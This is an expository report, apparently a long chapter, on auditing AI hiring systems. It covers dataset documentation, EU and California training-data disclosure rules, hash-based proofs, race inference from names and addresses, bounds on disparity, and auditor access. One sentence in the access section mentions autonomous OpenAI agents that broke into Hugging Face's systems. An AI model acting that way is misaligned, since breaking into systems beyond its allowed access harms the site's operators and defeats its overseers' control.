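Data statements, which Bender and Friedman proposed in 2018, describe the variety of language in a text dataset and the backgrounds of the people who wrote and labelled the text. An auditor could use one to check whether a résumé collection includes many writers whose first language is not English. The Dataset Nutrition Label, from the same year, is mostly numerical and shows how often each value occurs and which values occur together.

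Dataset cards, the pages that accompany datasets on sharing sites such as Hugging Face, are shorter than datasheets. They combine a description with tags for language, size and licence. Machine-readable metadata puts such facts into fixed fields that a program can search. With Croissant, a metadata format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, a developer can search thousands of datasets for those that allow commercial use, or check automatically that a downloaded file is the one described. But fixed fields are poorly suited to explaining why recruiters changed their criteria midway, so a hiring dataset also needs a datasheet.

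These are entries from a datasheet for an invented hiring dataset, with the question that each would help an auditor answer.

| Section | Entry | Audit question |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Collected to manage recruitment. Reused to predict whether a recruiter would invite the applicant to interview. | Does the target measure ability or past recruiters' preferences? |
| Composition | 61,400 applications for warehouse jobs, 2021 to 2025. 9% of applicants declared a disability. | Are there enough disabled applicants to learn from and test on? |
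| Collection | Online applications only. Agency applicants are missing. | Who will the model assess that it has never seen? |
| Labelling | 31 recruiters. Until March 2023, written guidance told them to query career breaks of over a year. | Did the instructions themselves disadvantage women? |
| Preprocessing | Removed 4,900 incomplete forms. | Did the exclusions fall more heavily on one group? |
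| Maintenance | Version 3.2, used to train models 14 to 17. | Did these data produce the model that rejected this applicant? |

The labelling entry would give the investigator in the career-break case a strong lead. The 4,900 forms in the preprocessing entry are only 8% of the total, but dropping them could affect one group much more than others. If 1,100 of them came from the roughly 5,500 applicants who declared a disability, the provider dropped 20% of that group and 7% of everyone else. A timed form that works badly with a screen reader could cause such a difference. The auditor needs the count by group to notice it, so an entry like "data cleaned for quality" would not help.

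The datasheet's inventors warn that it is not meant to track versions or to prove what a dataset contains. An auditor should therefore treat the entries as claims and check a sample of them against the dataset's files.

### How often the documents exist and are accurate

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a study of 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face. The study found that only 44.2% of models had a model card, which documents a model as a datasheet documents a dataset, and that the cards varied widely in structure and content. Yang, Liang and Zou examined 7,433 dataset cards on the same site in 2024 and found that these were also uneven. Every suggested section was filled in on 86% of the cards for the hundred most downloaded datasets, compared with 8% of the cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded.

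A completed card can still be wrong. For *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), legal and AI experts traced the sources and licences of 1,858 text datasets in 44 widely used collections. They found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%, presumably among the licences they did list. A licence is one of the easier facts to record, because the dataset's creator has usually written it down. Who labelled the data and whom the collectors missed are harder to reconstruct later, so entries about them may well be less reliable.

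Wrong documentation can also invalidate a fairness test. Researchers have long used a dataset called German Credit to compare how models treat men and women. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping showed that its standard code table was wrong. A code listed as "female" also covered single men, so nobody can reliably tell the applicants' sex from the file. Results that compare the sexes are therefore unreliable.

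Good documentation takes a lot of work, especially after the fact. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) includes full datasheets for three popular datasets, including German Credit, but considers it infeasible to do the same for the rest of the field and provides shorter "data briefs" instead. All these studies concern public datasets, but an employer's private hiring records have fewer outside users to notice mistakes.

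### Training summaries under the EU AI Act

A provider that builds a screening tool on another developer's language model also depends on that developer's records. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can serve many tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for this summary. The first part covers the developer, the model and the rough amount of each kind of data. The second covers sources, including public datasets, licensed data, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data (generated by other AI models). The third covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content.

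According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must publish the summary on its website by the time it releases the model, and review it every six months if it trains the model further. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later. Developers have until August 2027 for models already on the market when the duty began.

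Most large developers ignored the form at first. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* describes how OpenAI released GPT-5 and Google released Gemini 3 with only very brief accounts of their training data. In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues searched for completed summaries and found four, none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also assessed a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, although Microsoft had not labelled it as a summary under the Act.

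Researchers scored each data summary on up to 242 items, giving each item 0, 0.5 or 1 and more weight to the important ones. Apertus, a Swiss public project, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. In the section on the use of public data, Microsoft wrote only that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations" on personal information. One researcher scored each summary and another checked the scores, which is weaker than having both score it separately. The researchers could not compare the answers with the actual data, so the scores also reflect how well each developer filled in the form.

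Many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, gave most of them a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The lab found that most developers named Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without saying which version they used, although each version contains different pages. None listed the websites they had crawled themselves, although the form asks for this. Some summaries were so hard to find that the lab came across them by accident.

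In a later count, reported in *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab found 80 summaries and 46 models that still appear to need one. Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France each received at least one A for transparency. No summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta received higher than a C+.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which received grades of C+ and D+, is a fair example of what the large developers publish. OpenAI discloses that it trained the model on ChatGPT conversations, subject to users' privacy settings, and on synthetic data from three of its earlier models. But it gives the amount of text only as "more than 10 trillion tokens" (fragments of words), and it lists categories such as "legal and government resources" instead of the main websites the form requires. OpenAI also says it filtered text for quality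 and safety but doesn't name the filters, so a hiring provider could not tell whether they had removed much African American Language, as some of the filters in the previous section did.

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, and contacted those that had not published the training data form. Fines can reach 3% of annual turnover. The AI Office can verify that a developer has filled in the form correctly, but the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* notes that the office will not check whether the developer used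 any particular work.

### California's AB 2013

California's law, AB 2013, applies to generative AI systems, which produce text, images or other content. It has been in force since 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022. Developers must address twelve topics on their websites, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data contain personal information or copyrighted material, and how the developer cleaned them. The law has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably rely on its unfair competition law to enforce it.

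AB 2013 would not cover a model that only scores applicants and generates no content. For tools built on language models, the disclosures so far are too general to help an auditor much. OpenAI and xAI name broad groups of sources, such as public internet data and data from users.

Comparing a company's disclosures can still raise useful questions. In its California disclosure, OpenAI says it began collecting data in about 2018. In the EU form for GPT-6 Astra, it dates its crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. There may be a simple explanation, such as an archive that someone else collected, but the EU form doesn't include one, so an auditor with the power to ask could start with this discrepancy.

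xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it is too vague, forces the company to speak and takes its trade secrets without compensation. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. He considered the disclosures likely to be commercial speech, which US courts allow governments to regulate more freely than other speech. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

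The judge decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. As Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out, this leaves open whether the law is constitutional. An appeal court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. One of its judges asked California's lawyer what would limit the state's power to demand information. A ruling for xAI could make it harder for other states to require even short public summaries.

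### Proving which data trained a model

A summary is only the developer's word. Cryptography offers a way to support it without publishing the data.

The developer computes a hash of the dataset and gives it to an auditor or publishes it. A hash is a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the data, and nobody can work out the data from it. To make individual records checkable, the developer hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains. For about a million records this takes 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, so the developer can prove that a particular record was in the dataset by disclosing that record and 20 hashes.

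A hash of the data file can show that the file has not changed, but not that the model was trained on it. To check that, somebody has to repeat the training. A typical hiring model takes minutes to train, so an auditor can do this at the provider's office without the data leaving the building. The auditor checks the file against its hash, runs the training code with the same settings, and sees whether it produces the same model.

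Repeating the training of a large language model would cost too much, but an auditor can repeat parts of it. The developer saves the model at regular intervals, and the auditor picks some intervals at random and runs them again. Suppose there are 100 intervals, the developer secretly used other data in five, and the auditor repeats ten. The chance that all five escape is

(90 ÷ 100) × (89 ÷ 99) × (88 ÷ 98) × (87 ÷ 97) × (86 ÷ 96) ≈ 0.58

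so the auditor has a 42% chance of catching the developer, at a tenth of the original computing cost. A 90% chance would take 37 intervals. In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a cheaper way to choose which intervals to repeat. A model tends to do slightly better on data it has just seen, so if it does no better on the data that the developer claims to have used in an interval, the auditor has reason to look there. An honest rerun may not match exactly, because parallel chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The auditor has to allow for small differences, and a dishonest developer can try to hide within that allowance.

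Both methods require the auditor to see at least some of the data. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer can show that it carried out a computation correctly while keeping the inputs secret, and the same technique can prove the result of a fairness test. These proofs take much more computing time than the other two methods. Kaizen, a system from 2024, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with ten million parameters. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take about 104 days, and language models are often thousands of times larger.

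For a hiring model, the supervised rerun needs few enough resources to be done routinely. It would expose a provider that had swapped its dataset, but it would not detect unfair labels that the provider's recruiters had given applicants.

### Trade secrets, privacy and copyright

Developers object that their models are good largely because of their choice of data. xAI argues that even a partial list of its sources could show rivals what to collect. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* reports that Judge Bernal accepted that training data could in principle be a trade secret, but found that xAI had not shown its own were unusually sensitive. The objection is weak against summaries as general as the current ones, since telling rivals that xAI uses public internet data reveals little. It is stronger against a full list of sources with the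 quantity of data from each.

The highest grades in Dublin show that some developers can disclose more, but those developers may also have less to lose by doing so. Apertus is a public project that used public datasets. Bria, which also scored well, trained its image model only on licensed data, for which the form requires relatively little information. A commercial developer could answer much of the objection by publishing a summary and showing the full record to auditors under a duty of confidentiality, which is one form of outside-the-box access.

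Privacy is a better reason for keeping hiring data unpublished, because the records include people's job histories and sometimes their disabilities. Privacy also limits what a provider may keep, since European data protection law generally requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need and gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances. Once a provider has erased some applicants' records from an old dataset, no auditor can rerun the training exactly. The provider can still preserve part of the evidence by keeping the hash, the counts by group and a note of how many records it erased. Someone who knows an applicant's name and date of birth could hash likely versions of the record until one matches, so the provider should add a secret random string to each record before hashing it.

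Copyright law gives developers a financial reason to be vague about their training data. The Law Society of Ireland warns that the EU summaries could expose developers to claims in other countries. The AI Act's drafters partly intended this risk, because they wanted the summaries to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. In its August review, the AI Accountability Lab found that no summary mentioned any of the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training.

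A developer that names a disputed source gives evidence to people who might sue it, while one that writes "general web content" risks a fine only if the AI Office decides that this is not detailed enough. Unless the office penalises such vague answers, developers will usually find them cheaper, and auditors looking for discrimination will have no better information than the copyright holders.

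## Finding out which groups people belong to

An auditor who compares selection rates needs to know whether the employer advanced each applicant and which group the applicant belongs to. The employer's log shows who advanced but often not which group they belong to. EU data protection law restricts the collection of "special categories" of data, such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age and gender are not among them, as Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues note in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025). In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026), Xin, Hooker and Huang explain that US rules generally bar lenders from asking about race but require mortgage lenders to ask.

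Organisations also have legal reasons not to ask people which groups they belong to. Most corporate legal teams advise against collecting this data unless a law requires it, according to *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences*, a white paper from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups. A company that finds discrimination and has no plan to correct it may be liable, so not collecting the data can look safer.

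### Asking people

The simplest way to find out which groups applicants belong to is to include a voluntary question on the application form. This is often the only practical way to learn about disability or religion, which names and addresses seldom reveal. But applicants gain little by answering, and some will suspect that the employer will use the answer against them. Partnership on AI describes self-reported data as often incomplete, unreliable and unrepresentative. An employer can reassure some applicants by keeping the answers in a separate file that neither the recruiters nor the model can access.

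How people describe themselves can also differ from how a recruiter sees them. In *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026), a research assistant tried to work out the race of 300 political scientists from public profiles and could not decide for 63 of them. A second person checked 75 of the 300 and agreed with 86.7% of the race labels that could be compared. If recruiters discriminate by appearance, self-reports will slightly misidentify the people affected.

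### Inferring race from names and addresses

When nobody has asked, US auditors often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). This method takes census figures on the race of people with a given surname and adjusts them for where the person lives:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The symbol ∝ means that the results must be scaled to add up to 1. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are White and 40% are Black. An applicant with this name lives in a district with 1 in 10,000 of the country's White residents and 5 in 10,000 of its Black residents. The products are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White and 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 for Black, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 2.0 ÷ 2.6, or 77%. In a district with 4 in 10,000 of the White residents and 1 in 10,000 of the Black residents, it would be 0.4 ÷ 2.8, or 14%. An auditor who gives everyone the most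 likely label would therefore classify the same applicant as Black in the first district and White in the second.

Xin and colleagues tested a version that also uses first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. These percentages come from their counts:

| Self-reported race | Labelled correctly | Labelled White |
|---|---|---|
| White | 91% | 91% |
| Hispanic | 79% | 13% |
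| Black | 65% | 32% |
| Asian | 57% | 21% |
| Other | 13% | 41% |

The paper gives the accuracy for Black voters as 73.9%, which is the share of people labelled Black who are Black. A reader of an audit should check which of the two figures it reports, because only the one in the table shows how many Black applicants the auditor failed to identify as Black.

Errors also vary systematically within a group. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) reports that BISG mislabelled about 40% of Black voters in the poorest areas of North Carolina and over 65% in the richest. A language model did not show this pattern. The census is another source of error. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that the census often undercounts minorities and that its surname files omit many of their rarer names.

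Surname changes at marriage cause further errors. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested the method on the records of more than 38 million voters in six states. It correctly identified 64.8% of Asian men but only 55.2% of Asian women, and 85.8% of Hispanic men but 79.0% of Hispanic women. It did worst with women who had taken the surname of a partner of another race. Among North Carolina women who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race with the same new surname, it identified 10.9% of the Hispanic women and 13.5% of the Asian women. Using their earlier surnames raised these figures to 50.6% and 40.1%. Some employers ask applicants for previous names for background checks, and using those names could avoid part of this error.

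Language models can have high accuracy because they leave the difficult cases unlabelled. Pipal and colleagues gave several tools the names of 17,998 North Carolina voters. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, labelled only half of the voters and left out three quarters of the Black voters, but 89.3% of the labels it gave were correct. An older program trained on voter files labelled everyone, and 78.5% of its labels were correct. Its accuracy rose to 94.1% when the researchers kept only the half of its labels with the highest confidence.

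### What wrong labels do to a measured gap

Suppose 1,000 White and 300 Black people apply, and a hiring model advances 50% of the White applicants and 39% of the Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.78, below four-fifths. An auditor who has only names and addresses labels 100 of the Black applicants White and 60 of the White applicants Black. If the mislabelled people advance at the same rate as the rest of their own group, the auditor finds:

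Labelled Black: (200 × 0.39 + 60 × 0.50) ÷ 260 = 108 ÷ 260 = 0.415

Labelled White: (940 × 0.50 + 100 × 0.39) ÷ 1,040 = 509 ÷ 1,040 = 0.489

The ratio is now 0.85, and the model appears to pass. Pipal and colleagues measured the same effect in voter records, where 20.4% of White and 73.3% of Black voters were registered Democrats. When they assigned each voter the most likely race, every tool understated this gap, by 36% to 65%.

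Wrong labels can also exaggerate a gap if the people the auditor mislabels differ from the rest of their group. Xin and colleagues matched voters to average car insurance prices for their postcode, age and sex. Black voters faced prices $2.66 a month higher than White voters did when the voters were grouped by self-reported race. The difference rose to $3.42 when they were grouped by inferred race, although mixing the groups at random would have reduced it to about $1.71. The inference method recognises Black people most easily in mostly Black areas, so an auditor who uses it can confuse the effect of race with the effect of living there.

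A confidence interval does not account for these errors. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) found that uncertainty in the BISG probabilities adds very little to the standard error, because the method's main problem is bias rather than random variation. A larger sample would therefore narrow the interval without removing the bias.

McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, proposed a correction called BIRDiE, which estimates race and outcome together. In tests by Pipal and colleagues, it came within three percentage points of the true gap in party registration. BIRDiE assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and are alike in other recorded ways. Married surnames can violate this assumption, and Dasanaike found that BIRDiE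 nearly doubled the gap in partisanship between Asian men and women. In hiring, the assumption also fails if recruiters react to the names themselves, which the "Emily" and "Lakisha" experiments were designed to detect. The method is better suited to a model that is not given names.

### Linking records through a statistics office

A trusted third party that already holds data on group membership can match them to the organisation's records and return only totals. The Dutch student finance agency DUO used this method to examine its checks on students who claimed a larger grant for living away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023, DUO gave students risk scores based on their type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. Earlier evidence of bias had relied on surnames and impressions, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024).

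In 2024 Statistics Netherlands supplied the origins of more than 300,000 students as group totals, rounded to the nearest ten, and published nothing about groups of fewer than ten people. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) compares students of non-European background with students of Dutch origin in 2014. The scoring rule labelled students of non-European background high risk 2.0 times as often, staff selected them for a home visit 6.2 times as often, and they were 3.0 times as likely to receive a visit that found nothing wrong. The inequality grew when staff chose whom to visit, so an audit of the scoring rule alone would have missed much of it. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced and suggests that their work instructions may have contributed to the inequality.

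The Dutch government apologised and set aside 61 million euros for compensation. A private employer could not repeat the exercise, because Holstege and colleagues report that private organisations cannot request these statistics. The rounding would also distort a small employer's results. If 14 of 40 applicants from a group advanced, the table would show 10 of 40, and their selection rate would appear to be 25% instead of 35%.

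Holstege and colleagues offer a fallback that needs no group data. A program sorts people into clusters by their other characteristics and looks for clusters with unusual outcomes. Among 214,599 students, it found one cluster in which the scoring rule had labelled 50% of students high risk, compared with 3% and 19% in the other two. The students in this cluster were mostly in vocational education and lived near their parents. However, the program used the same three characteristics as the scoring rule, so its results largely reproduced the rule. The researchers still needed the official statistics to estimate that 41% of the cluster had a non-European background.

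### Inventing the applicants

An auditor who writes the test applications already knows which group each one represents. Matched résumés can therefore show whether a system reacts to a name or the mention of a disability, without anyone collecting sensitive data. They do not show how often the system selects real applicants from each group, since those applicants also differ in their careers.

The chosen name also has to suggest the intended group. In the study by Pipal and colleagues, a tool that saw only surnames labelled 82% of Black voters as White, so a test that uses typical surnames might give almost no indication of the intended group.

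### When some people's group is unknown

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs with an employer. The employer selects 150 of the 300 who say they belong to group A and 126 of the 300 who say they belong to group B. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.42, which gives B an impact ratio of 0.84. The other 400 applicants don't state their group, and the employer selects 180 of them.

Assume that everyone who left it blank belongs to A or B. The result is worst for B if all 180 selected people belong to A and all 220 rejected people belong to B:

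B: 126 ÷ (300 + 220) = 0.242

A: (150 + 180) ÷ (300 + 180) = 0.688

B's rate ÷ A's rate = 0.35

It is best for B if the reverse is true:

B: (126 + 180) ÷ (300 + 180) = 0.638

A: 150 ÷ (300 + 220) = 0.288

B's rate ÷ A's rate = 2.21

At this extreme, A is the disadvantaged group, with an impact ratio of 0.45. Both extremes use the same totals, so the similar selection rates among people who left the question blank (45%) and those who answered (46%) do not rule out either one.

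More information or stronger assumptions narrow the range:

| What the auditor knows or assumes about the 400 | B's rate ÷ A's rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the totals | 0.35 to 2.21 |
| 200 belong to each group | 0.38 to 2.04 |
| 200 belong to each group, and each group's selection rate is within ten points of the rate among its recorded members | 0.71 to 0.98 |
| Each group's selection rate equals the rate among its recorded members | 0.84 |

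Knowing the make-up of the 400 hardly helps, because the auditor also needs to know who was selected. An auditor who leaves out people whose group is unknown is making the assumption in the last row, often without stating it. New York's published hiring audits and the pymetrics study both lack group data for some people.

This assumption can fail badly. In the voter data, Pipal and colleagues found that White voters were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters. Claude Haiku's labels overstated this gap by 6.0 years, 4.4 of them because it answered "Unknown" more often for older Black voters. In hiring, people who expect discrimination may be more likely to leave the question blank.

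The best remedy is to go back and ask people which group they belong to. Suppose the auditor contacts a random 45 of the 180 selected people and a random 55 of the 220 rejected people, and everyone answers. If 20 of the selected and 30 of the rejected belong to B, scaling up by four adds 80 selected and 120 rejected people to B, and 100 of each to A. The selection rates are then 206 ÷ 500 for B and 250 ÷ 500 for A, a ratio of 0.82. The 95% interval from sampling is roughly 0.71 to 0.96, which is about as narrow as the range in the third row of the table and requires no assumptions about the rates. If some people refuse again, the auditor has to calculate new extremes for them.

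Xin and colleagues describe work by Kallus and others showing that names and addresses can also narrow the range of possible disparities, but usually not enough to identify the true one.

### The EU's permission to use sensitive data

Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment that also postponed the high-risk duties, replaced this provision with a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. This matters in hiring because the employer usually holds the applicants' records, while the provider may never see them.

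The processing must be "strictly necessary", and six conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- It controls and documents access, and only authorised people bound by confidentiality may see the data.
- It does not transmit the data to other parties or let them have access.
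- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

Read literally, the fourth condition stops an employer from giving applicants' ethnicity to an outside auditor. The employer could instead run a program supplied by the auditor and send back only the counts, but the auditor would then have to trust the employer's files.

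For the newly covered organisations, the bias must also be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. The article explicitly does not oblige them to look for bias, and it does not require applicants to disclose anything.

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, so providers can use the permission to prepare before the high-risk duties begin. An article on Mondaq reports that the EU's data protection authorities had asked for the permission to be limited to cases where the risk of harm from bias is "sufficiently serious". The final text does not use that phrase, but it keeps the strict necessity requirement for everyone.

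### Whether organisations should hold the data at all

People whose ethnicity, religion or sexuality has been used against them have reason to distrust a new database that records it, even one meant to protect them. Partnership on AI warns that the data could be used in ways people didn't agree to, that surveillance could increase, and that the categories could misrepresent people. It also warns that private companies would get to decide what counts as discrimination. In its view, testing for bias can distract from whether to use a system at all, as with risk scores that keep people in jail before trial.

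The same paper accepts that without the data, discrimination can stay hidden and some groups can remain invisible to institutions. The Dutch case supports this. Holstege and colleagues write that the unequal treatment went unnoticed for over ten years, even though the rule used only three ordinary facts about each student.

In that case DUO received only totals, which also weakens the argument that the organisation under suspicion must hold the data itself. This kind of linkage addresses much of the worry about misuse, but not the objection to the categories. Under the Dutch definition, a student with one Canadian parent and a student born in Morocco both have a "non-European migration background", so a group total could hide very different treatment of the two.

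## Getting enough access to test the system

An auditor who knows each applicant's group still has to find out how the system treats those applicants. The provider, the deployer and the law affect how much an outsider can see, and an auditor can't answer some questions without the right kind of access.

### What each level of access can show

An auditor with black-box access can submit inputs and see outputs. For a hiring model, the auditor can test whether the same résumé does worse under the name "Lakisha" than under "Emily", or run a thousand old applications through the model and compare selection rates. The auditor can also try cases that have not come up yet, but can't tell from the outputs what the provider trained the model to predict or what recruiters do with the result.

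Grey-box access also lets an auditor see part of what happens inside the model, often the raw score behind a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a model advances everyone who scores above 0.5, and changing the name on a résumé lowers its score from 0.71 to 0.62. An auditor who sees only the decisions would see "advance" both times and miss the effect.

White-box access covers the model's parameters and everything it computes. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that may tailor its answers to the user's politics. An auditor who tries many conversations and sees no tailoring may have missed the cases where it happens. If the auditor examines the model's internal values and still can't tell conservative users from liberal ones, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot treats them alike. An auditor could similarly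 look for an applicant's sex inside a hiring model. But the model might contain that information without using it, and a poor search might miss it.

Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, documents and records of use, which can explain why a system behaves as it does. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes how Facebook in about 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts. In 2019, the company's data scientists found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. The public learned of the problem from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the ranking objective could have questioned it much earlier.

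The same data and training procedure can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness, so auditors cannot tell from documents alone how a particular model behaves. Cen and Alur therefore consider black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit. They add that this kind of test works better on models than on people. Recruiters who know that an auditor is watching can change how they rate applications, whereas a model's answers show how it would behave in practice, as long as the answers come from the model in use.

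Vadlamani and colleagues list the access that different auditors typically get. Internal teams have white-box access, trusted third parties have grey-box access, and regulators have one or the other. Outside researchers and users usually have only black-box access.

### Access without an invitation

The simplest way to audit a system without being invited is to create test accounts that imitate users. On a recruitment site, an auditor can set up matched profiles of a man and a woman and record which jobs the site shows each one. Test applications to an employer reveal less about its screening model, because the auditor sees only the final reply and cannot tell whether the model or a recruiter made the decision.

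Scraping, in which a program copies what a website displays, collects far more data, but only what the site makes visible. Employers, for example, do not publish lists of rejected applicants. Scraping can also conflict with research ethics if it gathers personal data without consent. Some platforms used to offer researchers official access to data, but they could withdraw it at any time. X ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its CrowdTangle research tool a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

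Users can also donate their own data, such as screenshots or files that a service lets them download. This solves the problem of consent, but the donors may not be typical users.

In the UK and the EU, people can also require an organisation to give them a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The copy comes from the organisation's internal systems and may include scores the person never saw. Auditors can learn much more about how a system treats groups from hundreds of these copies than from one.

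### What Uber drivers learned from their own data

In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) used personal-data requests to study how Uber pays drivers in the UK. Uber used to keep a fixed share of each fare, at first 20% and later 25%. In 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, in which an algorithm sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately, using some factors that Uber does not disclose. Drivers could no longer see what the passenger had paid, and Uber bars them from asking.

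Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit organisation for gig workers, made the requests on behalf of 258 drivers who volunteered. Their data covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Each driver's data arrived in 40 to 45 files, with no trip number linking payments to trips, so the researchers had to match payments to trips by time. They also had no usable fares from February 2022 to February 2023, because the meaning of the fare field had apparently changed.

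To protect the drivers' privacy, the researchers removed names and email addresses and replaced each driver's ID with a code. Worker Info Exchange could trace the code back to a driver, but the researchers could not.

| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for jobs | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, counting only time on jobs | £37.01 | £35.91 |
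| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |

The pay figures compare inflation-adjusted pay from the year before the change with pay from the year after, and do not deduct the drivers' costs. Of the 114 drivers with data for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change.

As Uber had said, its average share of a fare remained stable, with a mean of 25%, but it now took a larger share of expensive trips. Suppose it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare. The two percentages average 25%, but Uber keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%. Binns and colleagues found that the amount Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. A weekly average share, which Uber has shown drivers since December 2024, would not reveal this pattern.

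The evidence that pay became less predictable is weaker. A model trained on trips from 2022 failed completely at predicting pay in 2023, but one trained on trips from 2017 did fairly well. If pay had simply stopped following old patterns, both should have failed, so changes in the data fields may partly explain the result.

The 258 drivers are a small part of the roughly 100,000 in the UK, and drivers who already had complaints about Uber may have been more likely to volunteer. The study also cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from other changes at the time, such as a growing number of drivers. Only about ten of the drivers (4%) were women, too few to compare men's and women's pay.

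Rejected job applicants could pool their data in the same way. However, to calculate a selection rate, an auditor also needs data from successful applicants, who have less reason to ask for their files.

### Access by agreement or by law

A contract can give an auditor far more access than an uninvited outsider could get. The researchers who studied pymetrics, for example, worked under a data agreement. But the company can also use the contract to decide what the auditor may ask. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation into how autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Three researchers carried it out over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public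 information from their report.

Companies restrict access partly because they fear leaks. Even black-box access carries this risk, since people have used ordinary queries to extract training data and to train cheaper copies of a model. Cen and Alur think the training procedure is arguably the most valuable secret behind a commercial product, so outside-the-box access, which includes details of how a model was trained, can be as sensitive as access to the model itself.

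Casper and colleagues describe technical, physical and legal safeguards. With technical safeguards, the provider keeps the model on its own servers, where the auditor can run tests but can't copy the parameters. In one version, the auditor develops the tests on a mock model with mock data, and the provider then runs them on the real ones. With physical safeguards, auditors work in a secure room at the company, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites. Legal safeguards include confidentiality clauses and conflict-of-interest rules like those for financial auditors. A hiring model is usually small enough to test in a secure room in a day or two, so cost is a poor reason for refusing access.

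Regulators can demand access, but the law limits what they and others may obtain. According to Cen and Alur, California's privacy law does not require businesses to divulge trade secrets in its risk assessments. European data protection law requires measures such as audits to be necessary and proportionate, so an auditor has reason to ask for applicants' scores and groups but not their names.

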